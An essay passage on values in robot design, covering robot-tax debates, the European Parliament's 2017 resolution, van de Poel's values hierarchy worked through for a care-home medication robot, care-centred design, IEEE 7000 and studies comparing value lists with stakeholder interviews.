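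*Navigating the future of work* (Ahn, 2024) argues for a robot tax that would support displaced workers and discourage automation where its benefits are marginal. Another argument for the tax is budgetary. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, as *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes, so job losses would reduce revenue just as more people needed help. The same paper lists alternatives that avoid counting robots, such as a tax on layoffs or equal tax rates for labour and capital.

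The main objection to a robot tax is that it would make everyone poorer by discouraging useful investment. Pringle recalls that former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called Gates's idea "protectionism against progress". The economist Robert Seamans argued that where robots complement workers, taxing the robots would also reduce hiring and wage growth. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings in January 2026, warned that a tax on owning or operating robots would fall on productive capital. Gates replies that a richer society can afford a little inefficiency to keep people employed.

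The Tax Foundation, an American research group, disputes that the tax code favours machines. It points out that firms can deduct wages in full but must spread the deduction for most long-lived equipment over several years. This is a good answer to Gates's point about write-offs, but it does not address the payroll tax, which employers pay on wages and not on robots.

The right rate for a robot tax depends on whether robots replace workers or help them, and the evidence from American factories and Japanese nursing homes supports different conclusions. Japan subsidises machines that a general robot tax would make more expensive. In an abstract on TaxProf Blog (2026), Choi and Connell argue that any fixed tax on automation does serious harm if it rests on the wrong assumption. They propose a rule that adjusts automatically, taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real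 wages rise. However, wages also fall for reasons unrelated to robots, such as a recession.

The European Parliament did not get as far as proposing a tax rate for robots. In her May 2016 draft for Parliament, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux suggested that companies might have to report how much robots contributed to their results, for tax and social security purposes. She also wanted member states to consider a basic income seriously. By February 2017 the clause called only for a general discussion of employment models and of the tax and social systems. Felix Reda (2017), a member of the Parliament, wrote on the eve of the vote that conservatives wanted to delete the whole clause because it mentioned a basic income. In Parliament's debate on 15 February, one speaker said that this was "not the time for new taxes" and that programmes to help workers adjust were better than a basic income.

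The deletion succeeded the next day. In remarks published by EU Reporter (2017), Delvaux complained that liberal and conservative groups had "rejected an open-minded and forward-looking debate". The Reuters headline relayed by Kirkpatrick (2017), *European parliament calls for robot law, rejects robot tax*, was a little too strong, because members had refused to open a discussion that might have led to a robot tax. On jobs and social security, the final resolution asks only for monitoring and study.

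In the United States, the argument has since moved towards software. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Such a tax would not apply to a welding robot that uses no language model.

### Why wealth seldom becomes a design requirement

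An inspector can check that a shutter covers a robot's lens in the bathroom, but can't tell from examining a bed monitor how it will affect wages. Two care homes may install identical monitors, and one may spend the hours saved on walks with residents while the other cuts its night shift. The difference depends on who owns the machine, who decides how to use it, and on what terms people work beside it. Engineers have little control over these conditions, but tax, labour law and public purchasing can change them.

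Japan subsidises robots for nursing homes, and it also standardises the prices that homes charge and requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. The staffing rule does little to protect jobs, because the average long-stay home had one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents and could have dismissed many of them while still complying.

Parliament's choice of legal basis also kept wealth out of the design rules. It asked for a directive under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the single market. That article expressly excludes tax measures and measures on the rights and interests of employees, so the directive could regulate robots but not the taxation of their work or the employment contracts of the people they replace.

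Repair is the clearest exception. If only the manufacturer can replace a care robot's battery or update its software, the home must pay what the manufacturer asks, or buy another robot when support ends. Parliament wanted robots to be repairable. For vital devices such as robotic prostheses, it suggested obliging manufacturers to give independent bodies the design instructions and source code, so that others could service the devices if the supplier stopped. It also favoured open standards, so that buyers would not depend on one company's systems. Engineers can build to such rules, which leave more money with the owner or patient.

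Low cost can be a design target too. In 2017 Japanese prefectures typically paid half the price of a care robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). A home therefore got back half the price of a 200,000-yen robot but only a tenth of the price of a million-yen one. For its customers to receive the full 50%, a manufacturer had to design a robot it could sell for 200,000 yen or less. But cheap components do not guarantee a cheap robot, because a manufacturer with few competitors can keep the savings.

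Insurance coverage determines who pays for robots, and its conditions can also influence their design. Japan's long-term care insurance covers eligible people over 40, so residents don't have to be rich to live in a care home with robots. Officials who fund robots also have to define them, and Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses information, makes decisions and responds physically. A switched-off robotic seal like the one in the Australian trial would not qualify, even if it comforted a resident as much as a working one.

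Making robots repairable, cheap and insured helps the people who buy or use them, but not a care assistant who loses her job to one. Design can protect her a little. Parliament asked that robots complement human abilities rather than replace them, and a powered suit for lifting residents fits that request because someone has to wear it. But a care home that used to send two assistants to each lift may now send one. Whether the other assistant keeps her job depends on her contract and the home's budget, which the suit's designer doesn't control.

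## From a value to a design requirement

The designer of a care robot has little control over wages, but a great deal over how often the robot repeats a reminder, what it says to a resident who refuses, and whom it tells. To use that control well, the designer has to translate a value such as "autonomy" into properties that somebody can check. Van de Poel proposed his values hierarchy in 2013 as a tool for this. People still have to make a judgement at every step, but the hierarchy makes those judgements visible to anyone who wants to dispute them.

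### Down the layers and up again

The three layers (values, norms and design requirements) can each have sublayers. In design, a norm is usually a goal for the product, such as "a hen should have enough living space", and a requirement under it might be a minimum floor area.

Working down from a value to a design requirement involves two activities. Conceptualisation means saying what the value is in general, which a philosopher can do without first-hand knowledge of a particular setting. Specification means adding the content that fits the value to one setting. For a care home, that requires knowing who works there and what they do.

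Privacy shows how much depends on the first activity. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of it: keeping information secret, controlling who gets it, and letting it flow only where people in that setting would find it appropriate. Suppose the care-home robot keeps a record of refused tablets. Designers who think of privacy as secrecy will have the robot store as little as possible and delete it soon. Those who think of it as control will add a screen on which the resident chooses who may look. Under the third conception, the nurse may see the record but the home's billing office may not, whatever the resident has chosen. A report on one of van de Poel's lectures, the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), proposes making conceptualisation a fourth layer, between values and norms. That seems right, since the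 usual three layers don't show this choice, which affects everything below it.

To work upwards, the designer takes a requirement and asks what it is for. In one of van de Poel's examples, a biofuel crop must be non-edible to avoid raising food prices. Avoiding higher food prices is for the sake of justice among people alive today, which is in turn for the sake of sustainability. The relation runs only one way, because nobody pursues sustainability for the sake of non-edible crops, and it ends at something people value for itself. Asking what a requirement is for is especially useful when a machine already exists. If nobody can say what a feature is for, it may be a leftover, or it may serve an undeclared value, such as the manager's convenience.

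### Two tests for norms and one for requirements

Van de Poel offers two tests of whether a norm adequately specifies a value. The norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and it must be sufficient. "Residents should take their medicine on time" may be a good response to health, but it isn't a response to autonomy. "The resident may refuse" is appropriate to autonomy but insufficient, because a robot could accept every refusal and still manipulate her into refusing less often.

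A requirement has to be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at, or how to achieve the aim. Specific requirements can still fall short of the value, so van de Poel asks in his slides whether meeting them would count as respecting it. A team should ask this about the requirements as a group. For example, a non-edible biofuel crop can still displace food crops and raise food prices, so his hierarchy also requires that the crop not compete for agricultural land.

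None of these steps is a deduction. Two people can agree that autonomy matters, and agree on everything that happens in a care home, and still disagree about whether a third reminder is too many. Approving of a value therefore doesn't automatically mean approving of the requirements derived from it, so a manufacturer that cites autonomy in its brochure still has to justify how many reminders its robot gives.

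### How much room a hen needs

Van de Poel's main example is housing for laying hens. The designers of battery cages, which hold hens in stacked rows, aimed at economic efficiency and set requirements for the number of eggs per hen and the feed needed to produce them. Critics objected that the cages neglected animal welfare, but that phrase was too general to guide a cage builder. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, made it more specific by asking what hens need in natural surroundings. Their answers became norms: enough living space, a nest to lay in, the chance to scratch and bathe in dust, and a perch to rest on.

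Governments then set numerical minimums. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, van de Poel's lecture gave the figures as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. That floor space is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. The EU's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) raised the minimum to 750 cm² per hen in "enriched" cages, of which 600 cm² must be usable. It allowed bare cages to continue temporarily, with 550 cm² per hen from 2003. According to EU Monitor's *Richtlijn 1999/74*, the directive banned bare cages from 2012 and required enriched cages to have a nest, litter for pecking and scratching, and 15 cm of perch per hen. For barns without cages, The Poultry Site's *Animal Welfare on the Farm* (2007) gives a maximum of nine hens per square metre, or about 1,110 cm² each, and a minimum of one nest for every seven hens.

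So to protect a single value, animal welfare, the same law required 550 cm² per hen in a bare cage, 750 cm² in an enriched cage and 1,110 cm² in a barn. Some of the difference has a practical explanation, because hens in a barn share the floor and can use space that others leave free. But a hen in a bare cage did not need less room than one in an enriched cage. The lower figure presumably gave farmers time to replace their equipment, a reason unrelated to animal welfare.

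The step from norms to requirements also left out dust-bathing. Ethologists had included it among the hens' needs, but the directive requires only litter in which hens can peck and scratch. A cage can therefore comply even if the litter is too thin to bathe in.

Van de Poel concedes that a critic might also ask why natural surroundings should be the standard for animal welfare. He mentions an alternative view, that welfare depends on how the animals feel, which researchers might measure through stress. On that view, a spacious barn where hens peck one another could be worse for their welfare than its floor area suggests.

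### The care-home robot, worked through

The same method works for the robot that reminds a resident about her tablets. The value is autonomy, and the first step is to define it. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, defines autonomy as freedom to think and make decisions without outside imposition or covert influence. It treats physical freedom and the practical capacity to act as part of a separate value, agency.

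The two parts of that definition each suggest a norm. The first is that nobody may impose a decision on the resident, so she may refuse a tablet and her refusal has to stand. The second rules out covert influence, so the robot must not steer her in ways she doesn't notice. The IoF2020 guide contains a norm much like the second, and one of its sample requirements is that a system should always reveal the options for action. The other requirements in the table, and all the numbers, are invented for illustration.

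| Norm | Design requirement | Pass-or-fail test |
|---|---|---|
| She may refuse | If she does not respond, the robot repeats the reminder at most twice, at least ten minutes apart | A tester stays silent through 20 reminders. The robot fails if it repeats any of them a third time or too soon |
| She may refuse | Once she has refused a dose, the robot does not mention that dose again | Testers refuse 50 doses in words that residents really use. The robot fails if it returns to any of them |
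| She may refuse | The robot reports a refusal to the nurse only if the drug is on a list, agreed with her doctor, of those dangerous to miss, or if it is her third refusal of that drug in a row | Testers act out a month of refusals. The robot fails if it sends one report too many or too few |
| No covert steering | The robot tells her before it sends a report | In the same month, the robot fails if it sends any report before telling her |
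| No covert steering | Every reminder offers three choices, "now", "later" and "skip", in the same size and at the same volume | An inspector checks every screen and recording. The robot fails if a choice is missing, smaller or quieter |
| No covert steering | After a refusal, the robot uses only approved sentences, none of them about feelings, in its usual voice | An inspector compares the replies in the log with the approved list and recordings. The robot fails on any unlisted sentence or change of voice |

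Asking the upward question shows the purpose of each row. The robot keeps quiet about a first refusal because a resident can hardly refuse if every "no" brings a nurse to her door. It tells her about its reports so that she can take them into account when she decides. The final row rules out a disappointed voice that would make people feel guilty to get them to take their pills.

That row also affects the robot's software. If a language model composes the robot's replies, no inspector can check in advance everything it might say about a tablet. The maker would have to restrict this part of the conversation to fixed sentences, even if the model may still compose replies on other topics, such as the weather or the grandchildren.

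### A second specification that contradicts the first

Another team could start from Li's relational conception, which holds that people are autonomous when they can make their own decisions within their relationships. The team's norm might be that no resident should be left to make a health decision alone if she would want to talk it over. The requirement would be that the robot reports every refusal to the nurse within 15 minutes, so that somebody can come and ask the resident about it. The robot would fail if it left any refusal unreported.

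Suppose a resident turns down an ordinary tablet for the first time. A robot must stay silent to pass the test in the table but send a report to pass this one, so no robot can pass both.

Each team has a good case. The resident may be refusing because the tablet makes her dizzy, and a nurse who asked would find out and could have the doctor change the dose. If the robot accepts the refusal, she has to choose between dizziness and no treatment. But a nurse with eight more rooms to visit may care less about the resident's reasons than about getting the tablet swallowed. Whether nurses more often ask or press depends on the home, but even an accurate count would not settle how much weight to give to being left alone.

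The hierarchy can show where the two teams disagree. Both value autonomy and reject covert steering, but they differ over whether deciding for oneself means deciding alone. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, van de Poel suggested in the lecture using the hierarchy to map people's opinions and find where they conflict. Teams can also share a conception of autonomy but disagree lower in the hierarchy. A resident who doesn't answer may be asleep or hard of hearing, or may have forgotten the first reminder. In those cases, a fourth reminder would give her a choice she would otherwise miss.

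Letting each resident choose her own rule is probably sensible, but the maker still has to set a default for those who never open the settings. Designers have methods for handling such conflicts, but they can't use them to show that one of the two specifications was a mistake.

### Starting from care

Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed Value Sensitive Design since the 1980s. It gives designers ways to build values into technology, but critics complain that it doesn't settle which values matter. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe (2016) answers this complaint for robots with care ethics, a tradition that starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities rather than from fixed duties or consequences alone. She calls the result Care Centred Value Sensitive Design.

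Its values come from the American political theorist Joan Tronto, who divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for meeting it, doing the physical work, and finding out how well the work has met the need. Each phase is judged by its own moral element: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and, in van Wynsberghe's version, reciprocity. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) notes that van Wynsberghe departs from Tronto on the last element. She gives the person receiving care an active part in it.

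The method applies only to care practices, which must meet two conditions. The practice must respond to a need, meaning something a person can't survive or be well without, and the giver and receiver must interact intentionally to meet it. A robot that serves beer fails the first condition, while a milking robot meets both because the cow walks up to it to have her udder relieved. By the same definition, a person in a coma can't take part in reciprocal care, although van Wynsberghe insists that such a person deserves care. This is a problem for care homes, because residents with advanced dementia depend heavily on good care but may also come close to failing the second condition.

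The researcher follows six steps. She visits the place and describes the practice before any robot arrives, then analyses how the four elements appear in it and who is responsible for what. Next she describes the robot, and then the practice again with the robot in it. She compares the two descriptions of the practice and recommends changes to the robot's design, its use, or policy.

In her slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe applies this to lifting a resident out of bed in a nursing home. Nurses already use a mechanical lift, which they work by remote control. She compares this with RI-MAN, a Japanese robot that lifts people by itself, and HAL, a powered suit that the nurse wears. The table shows who or what provides each element.

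| Element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse, who may be watching the remote control | The robot | The nurse and the resident |
| Responsibility | The nurse and the lift | The robot | The nurse and the suit |
| Competence | The lift, for angle and speed but not for conversation | The robot | The nurse and the suit |
| Reciprocity | The nurse, who is present and can judge how it went | The robot | The nurse and the resident |

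She concludes that HAL is the ethically sound choice for a nursing home, but that RI-MAN may be acceptable in private homes. Her main reason is trust. A nurse who lifts or washes a resident well earns trust that will help later, when the nurse asks about symptoms or brings medicine. If the robot does all the lifting, the resident may come to trust the robot instead. A designer who considered lifting and giving medicine separately would miss this.

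The connection also strengthens the case for telling the nurse about refusals. The University of Twente's *designing robots with care*, a news item about van Wynsberghe's work, includes the objection that robots can't persuade a patient to take a drug she needs. Language models can now argue at length for taking a tablet, so the better objection today is that the resident has less reason to trust a robot's arguments.

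The comparison can produce requirements as well as a judgment. To protect attentiveness, a team might require that the nurse can complete a lift without looking away from the resident for more than two seconds at a time, and check this on video. The present lift would probably fail, but a control that the nurse can work by touch might let it pass, at a much lower price than a powered suit. Describing the old practice accurately helps because the team then judges a new robot against a lift that already prevents eye contact, rather than against an ideal nurse with unlimited strength.

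### An attempt with a real robot

Van Wynsberghe's verdict on lifting is based on descriptions of the machines, and the slides report no trial with residents. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, by researchers who work on similar problems, describes her approach as widely acclaimed but reports that they know of no empirical study that followed it.

Landuyt (2026), in the Delft master's thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, has since used the method inside a robotics company to program how a wheeled robot passes people in corridors. Landuyt found that the six steps go straight from describing a robot to evaluating it, and don't cover the months of programming in between. Landuyt therefore added a separate development phase modelled on ordinary engineering practice. In this phase, engineers record their technical trade-offs as ethical decisions.

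Interviews showed that engineers and care staff understood the elements of care differently. One engineer described attentiveness as "a trigger", in which a sensor detects that a patient has left the bed and sends an alarm. A care worker described it as contact, the feeling that something is moving along with you. Both could agree that attentiveness mattered without noticing that they meant different things by it. To address this difference, Landuyt used van de Poel's hierarchy to translate the care values into technical requirements before the programming began. Attentiveness, for example, became a requirement that the robot distinguish people from fixed obstacles.

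Twenty people, including care workers, managers and engineers, then compared two navigation programs. The standard one tended to keep to its path and stop when someone was in the way, while the other curved aside early. Hospital participants mostly preferred the standard program and found the other erratic or inefficient. Participants in elderly care saw the early curve as attentive and the stopping as a failure to respond. Landuyt ended up with contradictory requirements. A hospital robot should keep to its path and expect people to adapt, while a care home robot should give way and assume that people can't adapt. Twenty people, most of them staff, are too few to establish what hospitals or care homes in general prefer. But the study shows that two specifications can contradict each other because of the setting, not only because of philosophy.

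### Passing the test and missing the value

A robot can meet every autonomy requirement in the table without giving its user any more autonomy. If residents wrongly believe that the robot reports everything, they may take tablets they don't want, and the robot will have a perfect record because they rarely refuse. Or the nurse may read the log each morning and badger the residents herself. Participants in van de Poel's lecture raised the same problem with light bulbs. When engineers made them more efficient, people responded by installing more lamps.

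Van de Poel replies that specification is only part of the work. Designers should also test prototypes to see whether the value is realised in use, including unintended uses, and keep monitoring the product afterwards. For the care home, this might mean asking residents in private, after three months, whether they know that they can say no. If refusals had fallen to zero, that would be a reason to investigate, not a success. This is a good reply, but it relies on someone paying for the checks after the maker has sold the robot. His audience also objected that a value can only be assessed for a whole system of people and machines, while the hierarchy breaks it down into components. He granted that the assessment would probably be harder in that case.

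Designers can also neglect values that are hard to measure in favour of those that are easy to measure. It is easier to program a robot to stay at least half a metre from people than to respect their dignity. Speaking about patients' experience of a robot, an engineer told Landuyt, "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account". The engineers cared about patients, but during technical work they focused on what they could measure.

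Measuring a neglected value doesn't necessarily help. Landuyt measured smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and set a limit of 5 m/s³ for comfort. In the hallway scenes, the program that curved aside scored between 3 and 4, and the standard program between 12 and 14. Hospital participants still preferred the standard program, and the smoother one often brought the robot within 45 cm of people. Van de Poel makes a related complaint that the fairness metrics computer scientists use leave out whether the procedure was fair and whether people received recognition.

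His remedy is to move back and forth between the general idea and the metric, and to develop new metrics where the old ones miss something. The hierarchy helps because a value with no requirements under it leaves a visible gap in the diagram. Some requirements can be checked without a number, such as "The robot tells her before it sends a report." Landuyt observed that the diagram gave engineers words for defending slower, more considerate behaviour against commercial pressure. That is encouraging, though he was part of the team and had drawn the diagram.

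It also matters who sees the judgements once they are in the machine. In the program that made the robot curve aside, Landuyt found a fixed number that made keeping to one side of a person count 5.5 times as much as progress towards the destination. Nobody could change it without editing the code. A care home would not have known that anyone had made this choice, or why.

The hardest objection is that the hierarchy takes for granted that the product should be designed. Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about hens should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach did not cover it. Van Wynsberghe's method does somewhat better because it starts with the care people give before there is a robot and can end by recommending a change of policy. A team that followed it might discover that residents refuse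 their pills because the morning round comes before breakfast, and that the home could move the round without buying anything.

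## Finding the values: ready-made lists against asking people

A design team has to identify a value before it can derive a requirement from it. It could take one from a published catalogue, such as the European Parliament's, or skip the catalogues and ask residents, nurses and visitors at the care home what matters to them. Designers disagree about which to do first, and the choice can determine which values influence the robot.

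### The case against starting from a list

Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, argues that value lists are too short and that they steer people's attention. She illustrates the first problem with two voice assistants. In 2017, when an American user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event". The first answer expresses compassion and the second mental toughness, and children may grow up hearing one or the other. A review of 84 sets of ethics guidelines found five values to be the most widely accepted: transparency, fairness, non-maleficence, accountability and privacy. Neither compassion nor mental toughness is among them, so a developer could respect all five and still not know which answer to program.

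The care-home robot raises the same difficulty whenever a resident says she is lonely. Parliament's list includes dignity and autonomy, but it gives a designer little help in deciding how the robot should reply.

Spiekermann's evidence that lists steer attention comes from students in Vienna, who analysed a system that tracked customers' locations in a fashion shop and was meant to help older people shop. One group had first read a list of values that included privacy, and it named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other group had no list, but visited the shop and talked to elderly customers. It concluded that the most important value was help, such as finding a sales assistant quickly, and that customers cared less about privacy once they got help in return.

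This comparison can't show that the list caused the difference, because only the group without the list visited the shop. A third group that read the list and then visited the shop would have separated the effect of the list from that of the visit. The system's stated purpose was to support older shoppers, so it isn't surprising that they valued its help. The example does show that privacy mattered less to these customers than a reader of value lists might assume.

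### What the people consulted forget

Supporters of lists can reply that people forget things, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Spiekermann's own research. The main case in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) is a start-up that planned video consultations with doctors. When people discussed privacy on this platform, they mentioned control over health data, security and anonymity, but not the right to move their data to another provider, the quality of the data, or limits on later uses. The researchers therefore completed the list from data protection law.

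People who are absent are even easier to forget. Residents and nurses may speak up for a roommate whom the robot films, but probably not for the people who will live beside the dump where its battery ends up. The report by UNESCO's commission covers electronic waste, so a team that read it would at least have to consider the issue.

A list can also set a minimum that the people consulted may not lower. Spiekermann accepts such a minimum. If shoppers rank help above privacy, she wants the team to check their ranking against the law and human rights agreements, and she says this check will put privacy first. A year later, she and Till Winkler wrote more cautiously that privacy "might be" ranked first, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law.

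Spiekermann also uses lists, but at the end. There is a good argument for this order, because people who have read a list can't easily forget it when they answer an open question, while a list is just as useful after the interviews as before them. Steven Umbrello and van de Poel propose nearly the reverse. As Vivienne Jia Zhong and Theresa Schmiedel explain in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, this method begins with values to promote, taken from the United Nations' development goals, and values to respect, taken from European guidelines, and ends with values specific to the setting. That order may suit a small manufacturer that can't afford many interviews, since the team will at least have covered the minimum if the money runs out halfway.

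### IEEE 7000 step by step

The most detailed procedure for asking people first is a technical standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, approved IEEE 7000 in June 2021, and IEEE (2021) lists it as active. The international standards bodies adopted the same text in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Spiekermann, who argues against lists, was vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 working group and so helped to create the method her argument favours.

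*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the adopted version of IEEE 7000, gives a care robot for a nursing home as an example of a suitable product. It sets out five processes, which *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains in more detail.

The team starts with a "concept of operations", a description of what the robot will do, where, for whom and with which data. In their 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler advise teams to visit the place if they can, to include people who are affected by the machine but don't use it, and to trace the data that goes to partner companies. For the care-home robot, this brings in the roommate, the visitors and the firm that stores the camera images, since a leak there could harm residents even if the robot itself is secure.

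Next comes the search for values. A facilitator called a Value Lead, who must keep existing lists from influencing the discussion, puts three questions to the project team and to representatives of the people affected. Each question comes from a moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it widely?
- Virtue ethics: what would its wide use do to people's character in the long run?
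- Duty ethics: which of the team's own principles does the system affect that are so important that the team wants society to preserve them?

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on it. The question about character is the least familiar to engineers. In the care home, it might lead someone to ask whether nurses will become less patient with refusals once a robot handles most of them.

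The Value Lead groups the answers into "core values", each with several "value qualities", the concrete forms it takes in this setting. The team draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps. Executives and representatives then rank the core values using seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept personal responsibility for the ranking. If the likely harm outweighs the good, they should abandon the product.

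Ranking the values gives managers a lot of power, because different values can lead to different products even when all of them are respectable. The researchers advised the telemedicine start-up to put knowledge first, which would have made the platform a place where doctors help one another with difficult cases. The chief executive chose equality instead, which made it a help desk that refers patients to specialists whatever their insurance.

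The team then writes an ethical value requirement for each value quality. This is an organisational or technical requirement that serves a value found relevant to the system. It is more exact than a norm in van de Poel's hierarchy and may include a testable threshold. Some of these requirements apply to the organisation rather than the machine. The fashion shop, for instance, would need enough staff to answer customers who press the help button.

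In the risk-based design process, engineers ask what could prevent each requirement from being met. They call each possible cause a threat and choose a control to counter it. When health, security or another critical value is at stake, they also estimate how likely the threat is and how much damage it could do, and record the risk that remains despite the control.

The fifth process, transparency management, runs alongside the others. The team records its decisions in a Value Register, where numbers connect each control to the value it serves. An entry for the care-home robot might look like this (the content is invented):

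| Number | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | Privacy |
| 1.1 | Value quality | A resident knows who will learn that she refused a tablet |
| 1.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | Before reporting a refusal, the robot names everyone who can read the report, in words that nine out of ten residents can repeat correctly |
| 1.1.1.1 | Threat | The home gives a new manager access, and the robot goes on naming only the nurse |
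| 1.1.1.2 | Control | The robot takes the names from the current access list each time |

If a programmer later wants to remove the control to save time, the register shows what would be lost. An auditor can also see who approved the ranking.

The standard states that following it can't guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the "moral capabilities and choices" of the people applying the standard. It also doesn't prescribe what is ethical, so a manufacturer could rank its values badly, document everything and still follow the procedure. The standard doesn't suit generic products such as camera systems, so the company that puts the camera into a care robot has to consider its use in bedrooms. Although the Value Lead must keep lists out of the discussion, the standard includes an annex of "typical ethical values" for information only.

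The procedure is also demanding. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that it changed 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, but said they would "definitely use it again". The executive at the telemedicine platform was less keen to hear about its possible harms, and even less keen to pay to prevent them.

### What the moral theories turn up

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* describes a test of the three questions with 71 master's students in information systems, who first had lectures on the theories. Each student analysed one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear, or the telemedicine platform. They produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues.

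The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, 583, compared with 386 for virtue ethics and 295 for duty ethics. But after the researchers merged ideas about the same value, each question had produced between 74 and 79 different values. The virtue question produced 44 of the study's 47 virtues, including courage, which a child might lose if a digital companion were always there. The duty question had the highest share of values that people want for their own sake, such as equality and freedom. It also drew many repeated answers. More than half the students named privacy, which many had already mentioned under the first question.

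The researchers compared the results with eleven themes from the review of 84 guidelines. Without using the list, the students had covered all eleven for each product, except that nobody raised environmental sustainability for the telemedicine platform and none of the 24 people who considered the teddy bear, a talking toy for small children, raised transparency. This is a good result for open questions, though the students had presumably heard plenty about privacy and fairness in the news. A list would still have reminded them to consider transparency for the toy.

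About half the ideas concerned the well-being of individuals, and only a tenth concerned society. The researchers also complain that the students almost ignored the environment, which seems too harsh, because an appendix records that a quarter of those who analysed the teddy bear or the courier app mentioned environmental protection. Still, a team that relied on these questions could easily miss the concentration of wealth that worried the European Parliament.

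No courier, child or patient took part, so the study tests trained students' ability to imagine other people's concerns, rather than the results of asking those people. It also had no group that worked from a list. In support of the method, Spiekermann and Winkler contrast the 12 values in the telemedicine company's business plan with the 467 positive and negative effects that their participants described, but the larger number includes repetitions. Spiekermann elsewhere gives 54 distinct harms and 63 distinct benefits, which is still far more than 12. Spiekermann and Winkler also report ten times as many harms as in ordinary product development. In the ordinary planning exercise, however, the students had worked from technology trends and the competition, and it seems that nobody had asked them to look for harms.

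### The HRI Value Compass, a list made of questions

Abbo and colleagues combine the two approaches in the HRI Value Compass, an online guide. It first asks who will use the robot, where, when and why, then goes through a list of values with questions about each.

The list came from a search of four databases for English-language papers from 2006 to 2023 on values and social robots in care, education and the home. The search found 2,079 records, and removing duplicates and papers that did not match the search left 734. Screening titles and abstracts reduced these to 57, and reading the full texts reduced them to 43, more than half of which were about health care. These papers provided 235 passages, which were sorted into 24 topics under nine values.

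They then invited fourteen experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology to review the resulting list. Six agreed to join two online focus groups, but the paper lists only five attendees. The experts looked for values in four invented scenarios before seeing the list, so it could not influence their first answers. The experts replaced "honour" with dignity and "equality" with equity, meaning that a robot should adapt to people's different needs. They also made agency a separate value from autonomy, as *RobotValues* does.

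The final list has eight values and 26 topics. A positive topic is a benefit or safeguard, and a negative one is a danger.

| Value | Positive topics | Negative topics |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Independence from other people's help; control, so that the robot never forces the user | Physical dependence on the robot |
| Connectedness | Companionship; helping people connect with each other | Replacing human contact |
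| Privacy | Users' access to their data; openness about what the robot monitors | Recording bystanders without consent; intrusion into private spaces; excessive data collection |
| Autonomy | – | Emotional attachment; manipulation |
| Equity | Fair treatment according to need; clear accountability | Bias against groups; ignoring individual circumstances |
| Dignity | Saying clearly that the robot is a machine | Tricking people into treating it as human; making them feel degraded |
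| Virtue | Setting a good example | Encouraging unkindness that carries over to people |
| Welfare | Education; a listener who doesn't judge; safety; well-being | – |

Splitting values into topics reminds a designer that one robot may both serve and damage a value such as connectedness. The blank cells are less helpful, because autonomy appears only as something robots endanger and welfare only as something they improve. Abbo and colleagues suggest that researchers may not consider social robots capable enough to threaten welfare, yet the research on Japanese nursing homes linked mobility robots to more falls. Jobs, the concentration of wealth and the environment have no topic of their own, perhaps because the search focused on interactions between a person and a robot.

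Abbo and colleagues admit that their list has a Western bias. Researchers in North America and Western Europe wrote the 43 papers, and the experts were European. Some studies had participants in Brazil or China, but Western researchers still chose most of the questions. The bias matters for a topic such as degradation, because reactions to a robot's help vary between cultures.

In a pilot study, 46 people with experience in human-robot interaction were asked to use the tool on two of the scenarios from the focus groups. Only 20 finished, half of them bachelor's or master's students, and they took 70 minutes on average. They scored its usability at 68 out of 100, about average for digital tools, and found it mentally demanding. On a five-point scale, they gave 4.1 to the statement that it made them think about parts of a scenario they hadn't considered before, but only 2.9 to the statement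 that they would use it in their own studies.

These scores may make the tool look better than it is, because the 26 people who dropped out probably liked it less. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows that participants felt they had found more values, but not whether they actually had. To find out, researchers could give the same scenarios to people without the tool and have independent judges compare the two groups' answers.

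### Twenty-three people and a robot escort

Zhong and Schmiedel went to a Swiss nursing home to ask about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments, find them and walk with them to the therapy room. Their study, published in September 2025, had 23 participants: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The interviews began with open questions about each of the robot's tasks. Participants then saw 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and chose the three most important for each task. The study also included two focus groups, and residents in one watched a real robot demonstrate some of the interactions.

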